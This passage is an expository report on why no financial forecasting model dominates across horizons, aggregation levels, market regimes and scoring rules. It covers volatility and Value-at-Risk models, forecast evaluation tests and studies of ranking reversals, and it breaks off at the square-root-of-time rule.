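# Why no single forecasting model dominates in finance: evidence across aggregation levels, market regimes and horizons

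## Forecasts, horizons, aggregation and scores

Financial forecasting is the prediction of prices or quantities derived from them, such as volatility, which is how widely prices swing. No single model is best everywhere. *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2026) tested ten models on the volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A model that switches between hidden market states had the smallest errors one day ahead, but a long-memory model did best 22 trading days ahead.

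The top-ranked model can change with a longer forecast horizon, a different level of aggregation, a new market regime or a different score.

### What forecasters predict

A return is the change in a price over a period, usually in logs and written as $r_t = \log(P_t/P_{t-1})$. Volatility is the typical size of those changes, regardless of direction. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they compute a proxy from prices within the day. Kilic sums the squares of the five-minute returns, 78 of them in a full session, to get the day's realized variance $RV_t$, whose square root is the realized volatility.

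Banks and their supervisors care more about large losses. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability, so daily losses should exceed a 99% VaR on about one day in a hundred. Forecasters often calculate VaR directly from a volatility forecast. Kilic divides each past return by its forecast volatility, finds the ratio that cuts off the worst 1%, and multiplies that ratio by the new forecast. Some forecasters also predict spreads, the gaps between prices or rates that ought to stay close together. Certain spreads widen when funding gets scarce, so people monitoring financial stress follow them.

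These targets differ greatly in how predictable they are. If traders could tell from yesterday's prices that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and the rise would happen today. *Modelling Financial Markets by Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) treats the absence of simple arbitrage as essentially equivalent to the absence of correlation between one return and the next. The size of moves can still be predictable, because traders who expect a large move tomorrow don't necessarily know whether to buy or sell the share. The evidence reviewed by Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* fits this. The autocorrelation of returns (their correlation with their own past) fades to roughly zero within about 15 minutes. The autocorrelation of the absolute size of five-minute returns on S&P 500 futures starts above 0.1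 and stays positive for at least 100 intervals.

Daily data show the same persistence. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) reports that, across 40 US stocks, one day's realized variance has an average correlation of 0.60 with the next day's and 0.10 with the value 22 trading days later. Past volatility therefore helps predict future volatility, and much of the competition between models is over how best to describe how that persistence fades.

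### Horizon, aggregation and regime

The horizon $h$ is how far ahead a forecast reaches, so Monday's forecast of Tuesday's volatility has $h = 1$. Kilic and Brini both use horizons of 1, 5 and 22 trading days, or a day, a week and a month. "A month ahead" can mean the volatility on the single day 22 days from now or the average over all 22 days. Both studies forecast the single day. Brini avoids the average because averages starting on neighbouring days share 21 of their 22 days, which makes the target look more persistent than the daily series is.

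If a forecaster makes the best use of the available information, its expected loss cannot fall as the horizon grows. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) uses this property as a test. If forecasts are systematically better at five days than at one, the one-day forecasts are not making the best use of the information. But the rule applies to each forecaster separately, so two models can both get worse as the horizon grows, at different rates, and their error curves can cross.

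Temporal aggregation means summing or averaging data over time, as when five daily log returns add up to one weekly return, and it changes the distribution of the data. Studies that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues review found that extreme returns become less anomalous as the interval lengthens, so a normal distribution fits five-minute returns very badly but returns over longer intervals somewhat better.

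Cross-sectional aggregation means grouping assets before modelling them, such as combining 40 stocks into one portfolio. It can also affect how long volatility persists. In Kilic's data, the autocorrelation of volatility decays more slowly for the S&P 500 than for the average stock, presumably because news about single firms averages out in an index.

A regime is a period in which a market behaves in a broadly consistent way, such as the quiet years from 2017 to 2019 or the Covid shock of February to April 2020. Dating a regime afterwards is easier than identifying the current one, which a forecaster has to guess from the data so far. A model that forecasts best in a crisis is of limited use to someone who recognizes the crisis late.

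### The models

The simplest forecasts need almost no estimation. A random walk forecast is the latest value, which for a share price means forecasting a return of zero. A historical mean forecast is the average of past values. Researchers use both as benchmarks, and for returns they are hard to beat.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict a series from a weighted sum of its recent values and recent forecast errors. If the series has no stable level to return to, the model is fitted to the differences between consecutive values instead. A model without this differencing step is called ARMA, and the effect of a shock in it eventually decays exponentially.

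GARCH models apply a similar idea to the variance of returns. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates one with

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.05 + 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

where $Z_{t-1}$ is yesterday's shock and $\sigma_t^2$ is today's variance. The long-run variance is $0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$. After a jolt, the expected gap from that level shrinks by 5% a day, so half of it has gone after about 14 days.

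The HAR model (heterogeneous autoregressive) is the standard benchmark for realized volatility, and it is just a regression on three averages:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta_1 y_t + \beta_5\,\bar{y}_{t,5} + \beta_{22}\,\bar{y}_{t,22},$$

where $y_t$ is today's volatility and the other two terms are its averages over the last week and month. Log-HAR is the same regression on log volatility.

ARFIMA models long memory directly with a fractional difference $(1-L)^d$, where $L$ shifts the series back one day and $d$ need not be a whole number. Brini cites $d \approx 0.4$ as typical for volatility. In the simplest model with that value, a shock of size 1 still adds 0.40 to the series after one day, 0.07 after 22 days and 0.03 after 100. An exponential decay that matched the figures for days 1 and 22 would fall to about 0.0001 by day 100. HAR's monthly average only partly reproduces this slow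 decline.

Regime-switching models have more than one set of coefficients. In a threshold model, an observed variable, such as the latest change in variance, determines which set applies. In a Markov-switching model, the state is hidden, and the forecast is the average of the states' forecasts, weighted by the estimated probability of each state. For example, if a calm state has a 70% probability and a volatility forecast of 0.8, and a turbulent state has a 30% probability and a forecast of 2.0, the combined forecast is 1.16.

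Tree ensembles are machine-learning models that combine many regression trees. A regression tree sorts days into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether last week's volatility was above 1.2%, and forecasts a constant for each group. XGBoost, the version in Kilic's comparison, adds up the forecasts of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) process the recent history in order and keep a running summary of it. Like trees, neural networks are attractive because nobody has to specify the form of the nonlinearity in advance.

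Time series foundation models are neural networks pretrained on large collections of series, from weather to retail sales. They can forecast a new series without training on it, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The nine that Brini tests range from under one million to 205 million parameters.

### Scores

Write $y_t$ for the outcome, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ for the residual. Over $n$ forecasts the two most familiar scores are mean squared error and mean absolute error:

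$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t e_t^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |e_t|.$$

For variance forecasts, researchers often prefer QLIKE, which compares the outcome with the forecast $F_t$ as a ratio:

$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(\frac{RV_t}{F_t} - \log\frac{RV_t}{F_t} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the realized variance is 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 have the same squared error, 0.25, but their QLIKE losses are 0.31 and 0.07. Forecasting too little risk costs much more than forecasting too much. (The formula here is Brini's. Kilic's version drops the terms that do not depend on the forecast and uses volatility instead of variance, so his values near 0.6 and Brini's near 0.2 are not comparable.)

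Some models issue a whole probability distribution. The log score is the logarithm of the density $p_t$ that the forecast gave to what happened:

$$\text{LogS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t).$$

A higher log score is better, unlike with the losses above. For example, suppose a forecast for tomorrow's return, in percent, is a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. If the return turns out to be −2.0, the residual is −2.1 and the log score is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - 2.1^2/2 = -3.12$. A second forecast with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2 has the same residual, because the residual doesn't depend on the forecast's width, but a better log score, −2.16. If the return had been 0.3, both residuals would have been 0.2, and the narrower forecast would have scored better, −0.94 against −1.62.

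Out-of-sample R² compares a model's squared error with that of a simple benchmark forecast $b_t$ on data that played no part in fitting:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - b_t)^2}.$$

A score of zero means no improvement on the benchmark, and a negative score means the model did worse. The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) uses the historical average as its benchmark. The median score for deep learning models was −0.029 on 12 datasets of returns, meaning about 3% more squared error than the historical average, but 0.624 on five datasets of basis spreads. These models forecast each series only from its own past, so other information might still improve forecasts of returns.

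Which forecast ranks best depends on the score. Gneiting explains that the mean of the predictive distribution minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error, so on skewed data the best forecast differs between the two scores.

### From scores to a verdict

A flexible model can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so serious comparisons make each forecast using only data available at the time. Brini fits each econometric model on the latest 1,000 trading days, forecasts the next day, then moves the window forward a day and refits. With 2,786 days of data per stock, this leaves 1,786 one-day forecasts. Kilic refits once a year, on either the last ten years or all data since 1996, using only days whose outcomes were already known. This safeguard is incomplete for the nine foundation models Brini tests, which were released in 2024 and 2025 and whose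 pretraining data may come from the same years as the test. Brini thinks leakage is unlikely to fully explain the results, since most of the nine do worse than Log-HAR, but cannot rule it out.

One model will always end up with the lower average loss. The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether the difference could be luck. Let $d_t$ be the loss of model A minus the loss of model B at time $t$. The null hypothesis is $E[d_t] = 0$, and the statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

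$$t_{\text{DM}} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar{d})}.$$

If the average difference is 0.020 and its standard error is 0.008, the statistic is 2.5. This exceeds the usual 5% cutoff of 1.96, so B is significantly better. The standard error has to allow for overlap, because when two 22-day-ahead forecasts are made a day apart, their errors come mostly from the same surprises.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, says the test needs very few assumptions, chiefly that the loss difference has a stable mean and stable covariances. In finance, even these may not hold. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) points out that standard tests judge the average over a whole sample, usually at a single horizon, and can miss periods when the model that did worse overall was more accurate. Returns also tend to have heavy tails, often with a tail index between two and five, which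 roughly means that the chance of a move larger than $x$ falls like $x^{-2}$ to $x^{-5}$. Squaring a return halves the index, and a variable with an index below two has infinite variance, so the usual standard error for squared-error losses on squared returns may not converge. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) develops a test for such series, but the case where the competing models' loss differences have tails of different heaviness remains open.

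With many models, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce false winners. The model confidence set addresses this by eliminating models step by step. As *Synergy in fertility forecasting* (2020) describes it, the procedure tests whether the models predict equally well, drops the worst performer if they do not, and repeats until it can no longer reject equality. The remaining models are those that the test cannot distinguish from the best.

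Membership in the model confidence set does little to distinguish between models, because noisy losses produce large sets. At the monthly horizon, every one of Brini's 17 models belongs to the set for a majority of the 40 stocks. Even at one day, the foundation model Lag-Llama stays in the set for most stocks, although its average QLIKE is 0.296, compared with 0.194 for the best model.

### Best everywhere and best on average

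*On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) defines a benchmark forecast as dominating a rival if the rival's expected loss is at least as high. In this report, a model dominates only if that holds against every rival, at every aggregation level, horizon and regime, and under every score (with the sign of the log score reversed, so that lower is better). A model therefore does not dominate if any rival has a lower expected loss in even one of these cases.

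Being best on average is much easier than dominating, and it depends on the weights. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 at one day and 3.0 at one month, while B has 1.5 and 2.0. With equal weights, B has the lower average loss, 1.75 against 2.00. With 80% of the weight on the daily forecast, A has the lower average, 1.4 against 1.6. Neither dominates, and more data would not settle which is better without a decision about what the forecasts are for. Real leaderboards also include models that lead on average but not on every dataset. *FinCast* (2025) presents a foundation model for finance that cuts mean squared error by 20% on average against other zero-shot methods. It ranks first on 23 of 36 datasets by that score and on 25 by mean absolute error, so another model did better on 13 and 11 datasets respectively.

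Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, makes the same distinction for horizons. Uniform superiority means a lower expected loss at every horizon, while average superiority allows better performance at one horizon to offset worse performance at another. Quaedvlieg also warns against reading too much into a table in which different models lead at different horizons, because in a finite sample even the true model will probably lose to a wrong one at some horizon. If two equally good models were compared in 23 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 69%. Real horizons are correlated, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

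Testing all horizons jointly is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to do correctly. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that Quaedvlieg's uniform test can have an error rate far from its nominal one, and they derive new critical values without changing the underlying concept. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* instead uses a test that searches all months and horizons at once and adjusts for the search. The null hypothesis is that one forecast never has a lower expected loss than the other. Rejecting it means that the first forecast is better for at least one month and horizon, which is enough to show that the second does not dominate.

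## Theory: why model rankings can reverse

The best-known argument that no model can be best everywhere is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Suppose a method has seen whether the market rose on each of ten days and must guess the eleventh. Each possible history in which the market rises on the eleventh day has a counterpart with the same first ten days in which it falls. If all histories get equal weight, no guessing rule is more accurate than a coin toss.

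The no-free-lunch theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this makes the training data worthless as evidence about the test data. Financial data are different because volatility persists, so a calm day helps predict the next day's volatility. Another version of the theorem holds that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly, but that task may never occur in a market.

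Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that real datasets share enough structure for one flexible model biased toward simple patterns to do well on many of them. Their evidence comes mostly from images, tables and number sequences. The direction of tomorrow's share price is much closer to random than any of those, so their conclusion may not apply to returns. Either way, we can't use the theorem to determine whether one model could perform best on all financial data. The reasons for reversals have to come from the models people use and the data they fit them to.

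### Why the true model would never lose

A forecaster who knew the true process, parameters included, would have the lowest expected loss at every horizon. The mean of the true conditional distribution minimizes expected squared error whether the target is one day away or 22, and the true distribution itself has the best expected log score. (This assumes that all forecasters have the same information.)

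If two models swap places in expected loss, neither is the true model with the right parameters. A model can fall short because its equation has the wrong form (misspecification) or because its coefficients, estimated from a limited sample, are wrong (estimation error). How much each error adds to expected loss depends on the horizon, the level of aggregation and the length of the training history, and it differs between models.

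### A change of lead with the horizon

A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), is enough to produce a reversal. Each value is $\varphi$ times the previous value plus a fresh shock, the long-run mean is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2$. Values $h$ days apart then have a correlation of $\varphi^h$. The random walk forecast therefore has a mean squared error of

$$E\left[(y_{t+h}-y_t)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\varphi^h\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\varphi^h).$$

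The mean forecast is always zero and has an error of $\sigma^2$ at every horizon. The random walk is therefore more accurate as long as $\varphi^h > 1/2$. With $\varphi = 0.95$, it is more accurate up to day 13 and less accurate from day 14 on.

The table gives the mean squared errors for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.95$. The last column is for a forecaster who has the right equation but has estimated $\varphi$ as 0.99.

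| Horizon (days) | Random walk | Mean | AR(1), true $\varphi$ | AR(1), $\varphi$ taken as 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 1.000 | 0.401 | 0.433 |
| 14 | 1.025 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.907 |
| 22 | 1.353 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 1.124 |

The random walk forecast assumes that shocks are permanent, and the mean forecast assumes that they have already faded. Both assumptions are wrong, but the first adds little error at one day and the second adds little after a few months. The last column shows that estimation error has a similar effect even when the equation is correct. An error of 0.04 in the coefficient barely reduces accuracy at one day, but from day 17 on, the mean is more accurate than the model's forecast.

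Model rankings can reverse even when the market does not change. The reversal between the one-day and one-month horizons in Kilic's volatility comparison, for example, could arise from a single stable process that both models describe imperfectly.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

There are two ways to forecast 22 days ahead with daily data. An iterated forecast runs a one-day model 22 times, treating each forecast as an observed value in the next step. A direct forecast comes from a separate regression whose dependent variable is the value 22 days ahead.

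Iterating is more efficient if the one-day model is right, because it estimates a few coefficients from the strongest relationship in the data. If the model is wrong, iterating compounds its errors. For example, Brini's average correlations for realized variance are 0.60 at one day and 0.10 at 22 days. An AR(1) fitted to the one-day correlation has a coefficient of 0.60, and $0.60^{22}$ is about 0.00001, so its iterated forecast for day 22 is almost exactly the mean. A direct regression at 22 days has a coefficient of 0.10, which reduces the squared error by only 1% compared with forecasting the mean.

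In practice iteration does better than this example suggests, because forecasters can give the one-day model more lags. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tried both approaches on 170 monthly US macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts were typically more accurate, particularly when the models could select long lags, and their relative performance improved with the horizon. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, conclude from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts are more accurate when estimation error is the main problem, as in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model gets the dynamics wrong. Another version of their paper, *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period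 Forecasting Problems*, adds that neither approach uniformly dominates.

Macroeconomic series are short, which favours iterated forecasts. Daily volatility series have thousands of observations and a long memory that simple models miss, so they could easily favour direct forecasts instead. The choice of method also complicates comparisons between model families. HAR forecasts are often direct, with new coefficients for each horizon, while GARCH forecasts are usually iterated. If HAR beats GARCH at 22 days, some of its advantage may come from the direct regression rather than from HAR's three averages.

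### What aggregation does to a GARCH model

Temporal aggregation changes which model fits the data, even when the market itself stays the same. Drost and Nijman (1993), in *Temporal Aggregation of GARCH Processes*, derived the weekly or monthly models implied by a daily GARCH model. The weekly or monthly returns still have GARCH-type variance, but with different parameters.

The persistence of a GARCH model is the share of a gap between today's variance and its long-run level that remains, on average, one period later. If persistence is 0.98 a day, then after 22 trading days the remaining share is

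$$0.98^{22} \approx 0.64.$$

A monthly model of the same market should therefore have a persistence of about 0.64. This is the same rate of decay as 0.98 per day, measured in longer steps, and in both models half of a volatility shock disappears in about 34 trading days. Using 0.98 in a monthly model would imply that 78% of a shock remains after a year, whereas the daily model implies about 0.5%.

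Rescaling the persistence is not enough to convert a GARCH model from one sampling frequency to another, because the class of models preserved under aggregation makes weaker assumptions than the one most people fit. In a "strong" GARCH model, the equation gives the actual conditional variance of the next return, and the shocks, divided by their volatility, are independent draws from a specified distribution. A "weak" GARCH model, as Alexander and Lazar explain, specifies no distribution, and its equation gives only the best linear prediction of the squared shock. Strong GARCH models generally do not remain in their class when the sampling frequency changes, but Drost and Nijman proved that symmetric weak GARCH(1,1) models, which have one lag of each term and treat rises and falls alike, do.

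Weekly returns can hide large daily moves. Suppose the market rises 3% on Monday, falls 3% on Tuesday and doesn't move for the rest of the week. The weekly return is about zero, so the week looks exceptionally calm in weekly data. The daily data contain two large shocks, which raise a daily model's variance forecast. Two weeks with identical weekly returns can thus leave the market in quite different states, and no model that uses only weekly returns can distinguish them.

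A strong GARCH model that is exactly right for daily returns is misspecified for weekly ones. Its variance forecasts may still be decent because the linear prediction holds after aggregation. But its log score and Value-at-Risk also depend on the assumed distribution, and aggregation changes the distribution of returns. The same class of model can therefore rank first on daily data and fail on weekly data, or do well on one score and badly on another at the same frequency.

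### Alignment, magnitude and instability

Reversals can also come from the size of the forecasts. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, split out-of-sample R² into three parts, using a forecast of zero as the benchmark. Let $y$ be the list of outcomes. Train the same model $M$ times, changing only the random seed or the training subsample, and call the forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and their average $\bar f$. The deviations from the average sum to zero, so the average squared error separates:

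$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert y - f_m\rVert^2 = \lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right expands to $\lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\langle y,\bar f\rangle + \lVert\bar f\rVert^2$. Now define

$$a = \frac{\langle y,\bar f\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert}, \qquad g = \frac{\lVert\bar f\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad u = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

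Dividing everything by $\lVert y\rVert^2$ and subtracting from one gives

$$R^2 = 2ag - g^2 - u.$$

Alignment $a$ is like a correlation between forecasts and outcomes, but without subtracting the means. Magnitude $g$, which Song and Ding call aggressiveness, is the size of the forecasts relative to the outcomes. Instability $u$ measures how much the forecasts vary from one training run to the next.

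Consider two forecasters of daily returns with no instability. The first has $a = 0.05$ and $g = 0.05$, which gives

$$R^2 = 2(0.05)(0.05) - 0.05^2 = 0.0025.$$

The second is better aligned, with $a = 0.08$, but makes bolder forecasts, with $g = 0.17$:

$$R^2 = 2(0.08)(0.17) - 0.17^2 = -0.0017.$$

The second forecaster has more information about the market but scores worse than a forecast of zero. For a given alignment, the score is highest when $g = a$, where it equals $a^2$. If the second forecaster multiplied every forecast by 0.47, its score would rise to 0.0064 and the ranking would flip without any new information. In practice, this factor has to be estimated from past data because the ideal one depends on the outcomes. Instability can also flip a ranking. With $u = 0.003$, even the first forecaster's score would fall to −0.0005, below that of a zero forecast. Averaging the forecasts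 of all the training runs removes this penalty.

Alignment is very low for returns, so there is little room for error in magnitude. With no instability, a model beats a forecast of zero only if $g$ is below $2a$. R² therefore penalizes a model heavily even if its only fault is that its forecasts are too large. This matters when the goal is to find the most informative model rather than one to use unadjusted.

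The identity is arithmetic and holds for any set of forecasts, so it can only split up a gap that has already appeared. Predicting a reversal requires some account of how the parts change with the training data.

### Longer histories reduce noise but add drift

If markets never changed, more history would always help. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, derive an upper bound for the case where they do. Up to constants, a model's squared error in excess of the best possible forecast is at most the sum of three terms:

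- misspecification, which falls as the model gets more flexible;
- estimation error, which rises with flexibility and falls with more data;
- drift, the largest distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the training data.

One example is an asset manager who fitted a model in mid-1990 to the previous five years of data. The oil shock of August 1990 made those years a poor guide, but there were too few observations after the shock to fit a new model. The theory also shows that no estimation method can avoid the drift term in the worst case. The proofs assume that different periods are independent, which is not true of market data, although one version of the result allows dependence through a hidden state.

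Song and Ding put the trade-off in a more explicit form. If $w$ is the number of past observations used for training, they write the excess loss of a model, apart from a remainder, as

$$L(w) = C + \frac{V}{w} + Kw + Dw^2,$$

where $C$ is the part that doesn't depend on the history, $V/w$ is the estimation variance and the last two terms are the cost of drift. The square has a simple origin. If the true coefficients move by a constant amount each day, the average training observation is $(w+1)/2$ days out of date, so the error in the coefficients grows roughly in proportion to $w$ and the squared error in proportion to $w^2$.

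For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, they solve for the best history. In the simplest case it is roughly

$$w^* \approx \left(\frac{2V}{Q}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $Q$ is the squared drift per day that remains after the penalty has shrunk the coefficients. If $2V/Q$ is one million, the best history is about 100 days. If the coefficients drift twice as fast, $Q$ quadruples and the best history drops to about 63 days. Noisier data raise $V$ and call for a longer one. This runs against the common instinct to discard old data whenever markets get rough: if the market has become noisier but its relationships haven't moved, discarding data makes the forecasts worse.

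Now compare a simple model with a flexible one. Suppose the flexible model has a fixed advantage of 0.05 because its equation is closer to the truth, but pays an extra $1/w$ in variance and an extra $0.000001\,w^2$ in drift. It wins when

$$0.05 > \frac{1}{w} + 0.000001\,w^2,$$

which holds for histories of 21 to 212 observations. With less data it is too noisy, and with more it absorbs too much of the outdated past. If its fixed advantage were below about 0.019, it would lose at every length. So the theory allows reversals but doesn't require them, and a model that leads at every training length is no embarrassment to it.

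Model rankings can also depend on how fast the relationship being forecast changes. Capponi and colleagues give an example that compares a straight-line model with a flexible one on a relationship with a slight curve and a drifting slope. The flexible model has the better bound when the slope drifts slowly relative to the size of the curve, and the straight-line model has the better bound when it drifts fast. Different models would therefore do better at different times in markets that are calm for years and then change suddenly.

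Song and Ding checked their formulas on simulated data. When the drift rate rose eightfold, from 0.002 to 0.016 per observation, the best history length for ridge regression fell from 128 observations to 32, the fourfold drop that the cube-root rule predicts. They then compared a linear ridge model with a quadratic one in 360 settings. The quadratic model includes the linear one as a special case, but it won none of the 120 comparisons in which the true relationship was linear, because its extra coefficients only added noise. It won 46 of 120 when two predictors interacted moderately and 78 of 120 when they interacted strongly. With gradual drift, a strong interaction and very noisy data, it lost with 64 observations or fewer and won with 128 or more.

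### A test on industry portfolios

The same paper also tests the idea on real data, following the design of Capponi and colleagues. It uses 129 predictors to model the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios in excess of the risk-free rate. The test runs from January 1990 to November 2016, and each model is refitted every month on the last 16 months, the last 64 months or all data so far.

Song and Ding count 14 model specifications. For the industry portfolios, they report results for six models that use one day of predictors and seven that use the last 20 or 60 days. These models include ridge regressions, tree ensembles, ordinary neural networks, recurrent networks and a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The table shows the average R² over six training runs for some of them.

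| Model | Days of predictors | 16 months | 64 months | Expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.295 |
| Ridge, tuned penalty | 1 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.360 |
| Ridge, fixed penalty | 1 | −0.091 | 0.326 | 0.339 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 0.287 | 0.323 | 0.330 |
| Ridge, fixed penalty | 20 | 0.140 | −0.213 | −1.153 |
| Small neural network | 20 | −0.084 | 0.057 | 0.162 |

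The random forest, which averages many regression trees, scores highest with 16 months of data, and tuned ridge regression scores highest with the longer windows. The forest leads by only 0.003 at 16 months, and the two models' 95% intervals overlap. Those intervals account for random variation between training runs but not for chance in the sample period, and the paper reports no test of equal accuracy. The forest's deficit of 0.065 with the expanding window is far more convincing. Among the models that use 60 days of predictors, the ranking of XGBoost and the Transformer also reverses by small margins, with XGBoost leading by 0.010 at 16 months and trailing by 0.005 with the expanding window.

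The ranking of ridge regression and neural networks reverses much more sharply, and the direction depends on how many days of predictors they use. With one day, fixed-penalty ridge is far behind the small network when the window is 16 months and slightly ahead when it is expanding. With 20 days, ridge starts ahead but falls far behind as the window grows. Each forecast then uses 2,580 inputs, and the fixed penalty is very weak relative to a large sample. Between the shortest and longest windows, the magnitude $g$ of the ridge forecasts rose from 0.61 to 1.06, making them larger than the returns, and instability rose from 0.05 to 0.82.

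That swap is largely due to tuning. With one day of predictors, ridge regression with a tuned penalty beats both neural networks at all three window lengths. Whether the ranking reverses at all depends on how the ridge penalty is set, so "ridge against neural networks" is too coarse a description of the comparison.

Song and Ding attribute the failures of complex models to surges in forecast magnitude, but their figures only partly support this. For the fixed-penalty ridge with 20 days of predictors, magnitude and instability explain the collapse. But when the random forest fell behind tuned ridge, its forecasts had become smaller, with $g$ dropping from 0.60 to 0.54. Its alignment also fell, from 0.61 to 0.56, while that of tuned ridge hardly changed. With 20 days of predictors, rescaling the forecasts changed the gap between XGBoost and the Transformer by at most 0.005. Old data seem to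 have made the forest's forecasts less accurate in direction, not just made them overconfident.

### How to read an R² of 0.35

A score of 0.355 means that the forest cut squared error by 35.5% relative to a forecast of zero. The typical error fell from about 1.41 to 1.13 percentage points a day. This almost certainly isn't next-day prediction, for which such a score would be extraordinary. The paper's appendix pairs each day's return with predictors from the same date. Some of these are monthly series, which Capponi and colleagues assign to every trading day of the month they describe, including the first. An R² of 0.35 therefore doesn't show that anyone could have forecast these returns the day before. The best average score that Capponi and colleagues report for the same 17 portfolios is 0.049, also against a forecast of zero, though they measure accuracy by month.

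The reversals are still evidence that training history affects rankings, because all models given the same number of days of predictors had the same inputs. They are weaker evidence about actual forecasting, where the signal is much fainter and noise matters more.

In a second panel, which is closer to real forecasting, Song and Ding predicted the next-day returns of individual US stocks from January 2021 to December 2024, again with three training windows and with 1, 20 or 60 days of predictors. XGBoost ranked first in all nine combinations, so there was no reversal at the top. But with 1 or 60 days of predictors its R² was negative, between about −0.001 and −0.002, so a forecast of zero would have beaten every model in those comparisons.

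XGBoost's lead over the neural networks also arose mostly because its forecasts were closer to zero. In a separate evaluation covering 2022 to 2024, the gaps in R² ranged from 0.20 to 1.03. Rescaling each model's forecasts using the previous 12 months shrank all nine gaps to less than 0.00015, almost entirely because it pushed the forecasts towards zero.

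## Experiments that vary the level of aggregation

An experiment on aggregation can change either the data that go into a forecast or the target being forecast. Fitting one model to daily returns and another to weekly returns, then using both to forecast the same ten-day loss, changes only the data. Forecasting the volatility of single stocks and then of an index changes the target. If daily data produce the best ten-day forecasts, that result is useful to a bank that must report a ten-day figure, but it doesn't show whether the same model would also be best for a one-day target or a single stock. Most of the experiments below keep the target fixed.

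### 255 forecasts of the same loss

Kole, Markwat and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting Value-at-Risk under Temporal and Portfolio Aggregation*, compared 255 ways to forecast the ten-day VaR of one portfolio. It holds 50% bonds, 30% shares, 10% real estate and 10% commodities, spread over eight indexes. They made 5,021 forecasts, one for each trading day from December 1993 to February 2014, always using the previous 1,000 trading days. The methods differ in five ways:

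- **Data frequency.** The model uses daily, weekly or biweekly (two-week) returns, so the same window holds 1,000, 200 or 100 observations.
- **Grouping.** It treats the eight indexes separately, combines them into three asset classes, or treats the whole portfolio as one series.
- **Volatility model.** The options are GARCH, GJR (a GARCH model in which falls can raise volatility more than rises do) and RiskMetrics, an industry standard in which one decay rate governs all variances and covariances. With several series, GARCH and GJR also need a model of correlations, which can be constant or changing.
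- **Distribution of shocks.** This can be normal, Student's t (which has fatter tails) or empirical, which reuses the shocks in the estimation window.
- **Route to ten days.** Daily and weekly models can reach the ten-day horizon by iterating or by scaling up a single forecast.

Two scores matter here. Coverage is the share of forecasts for which the loss exceeded the VaR, which should be 1% for a 99% VaR. The tick loss also takes into account how far the outcome was from the forecast. If $q_t$ is the forecast of the return that only 1% of outcomes should fall below, and $e_t = r_t - q_t$, then

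$$L_t = \begin{cases} 0.01\,e_t & \text{if } e_t \ge 0,\\ 0.99\,|e_t| & \text{if } e_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the forecast is −5%. A return of +1% gives a penalty of 0.06, and a return of −7% gives a penalty of 1.98. A forecaster could avoid nearly all violations by always forecasting an enormous loss, but would then incur a small penalty every day.

### The square-root-of-time rule

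If returns on different days are uncorrelated and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, their sum over $h$ days has variance $h\sigma^2$ and volatility $\sqrt{h}\,\sigma$. The square-root-of-time rule applies the same factor to VaR:

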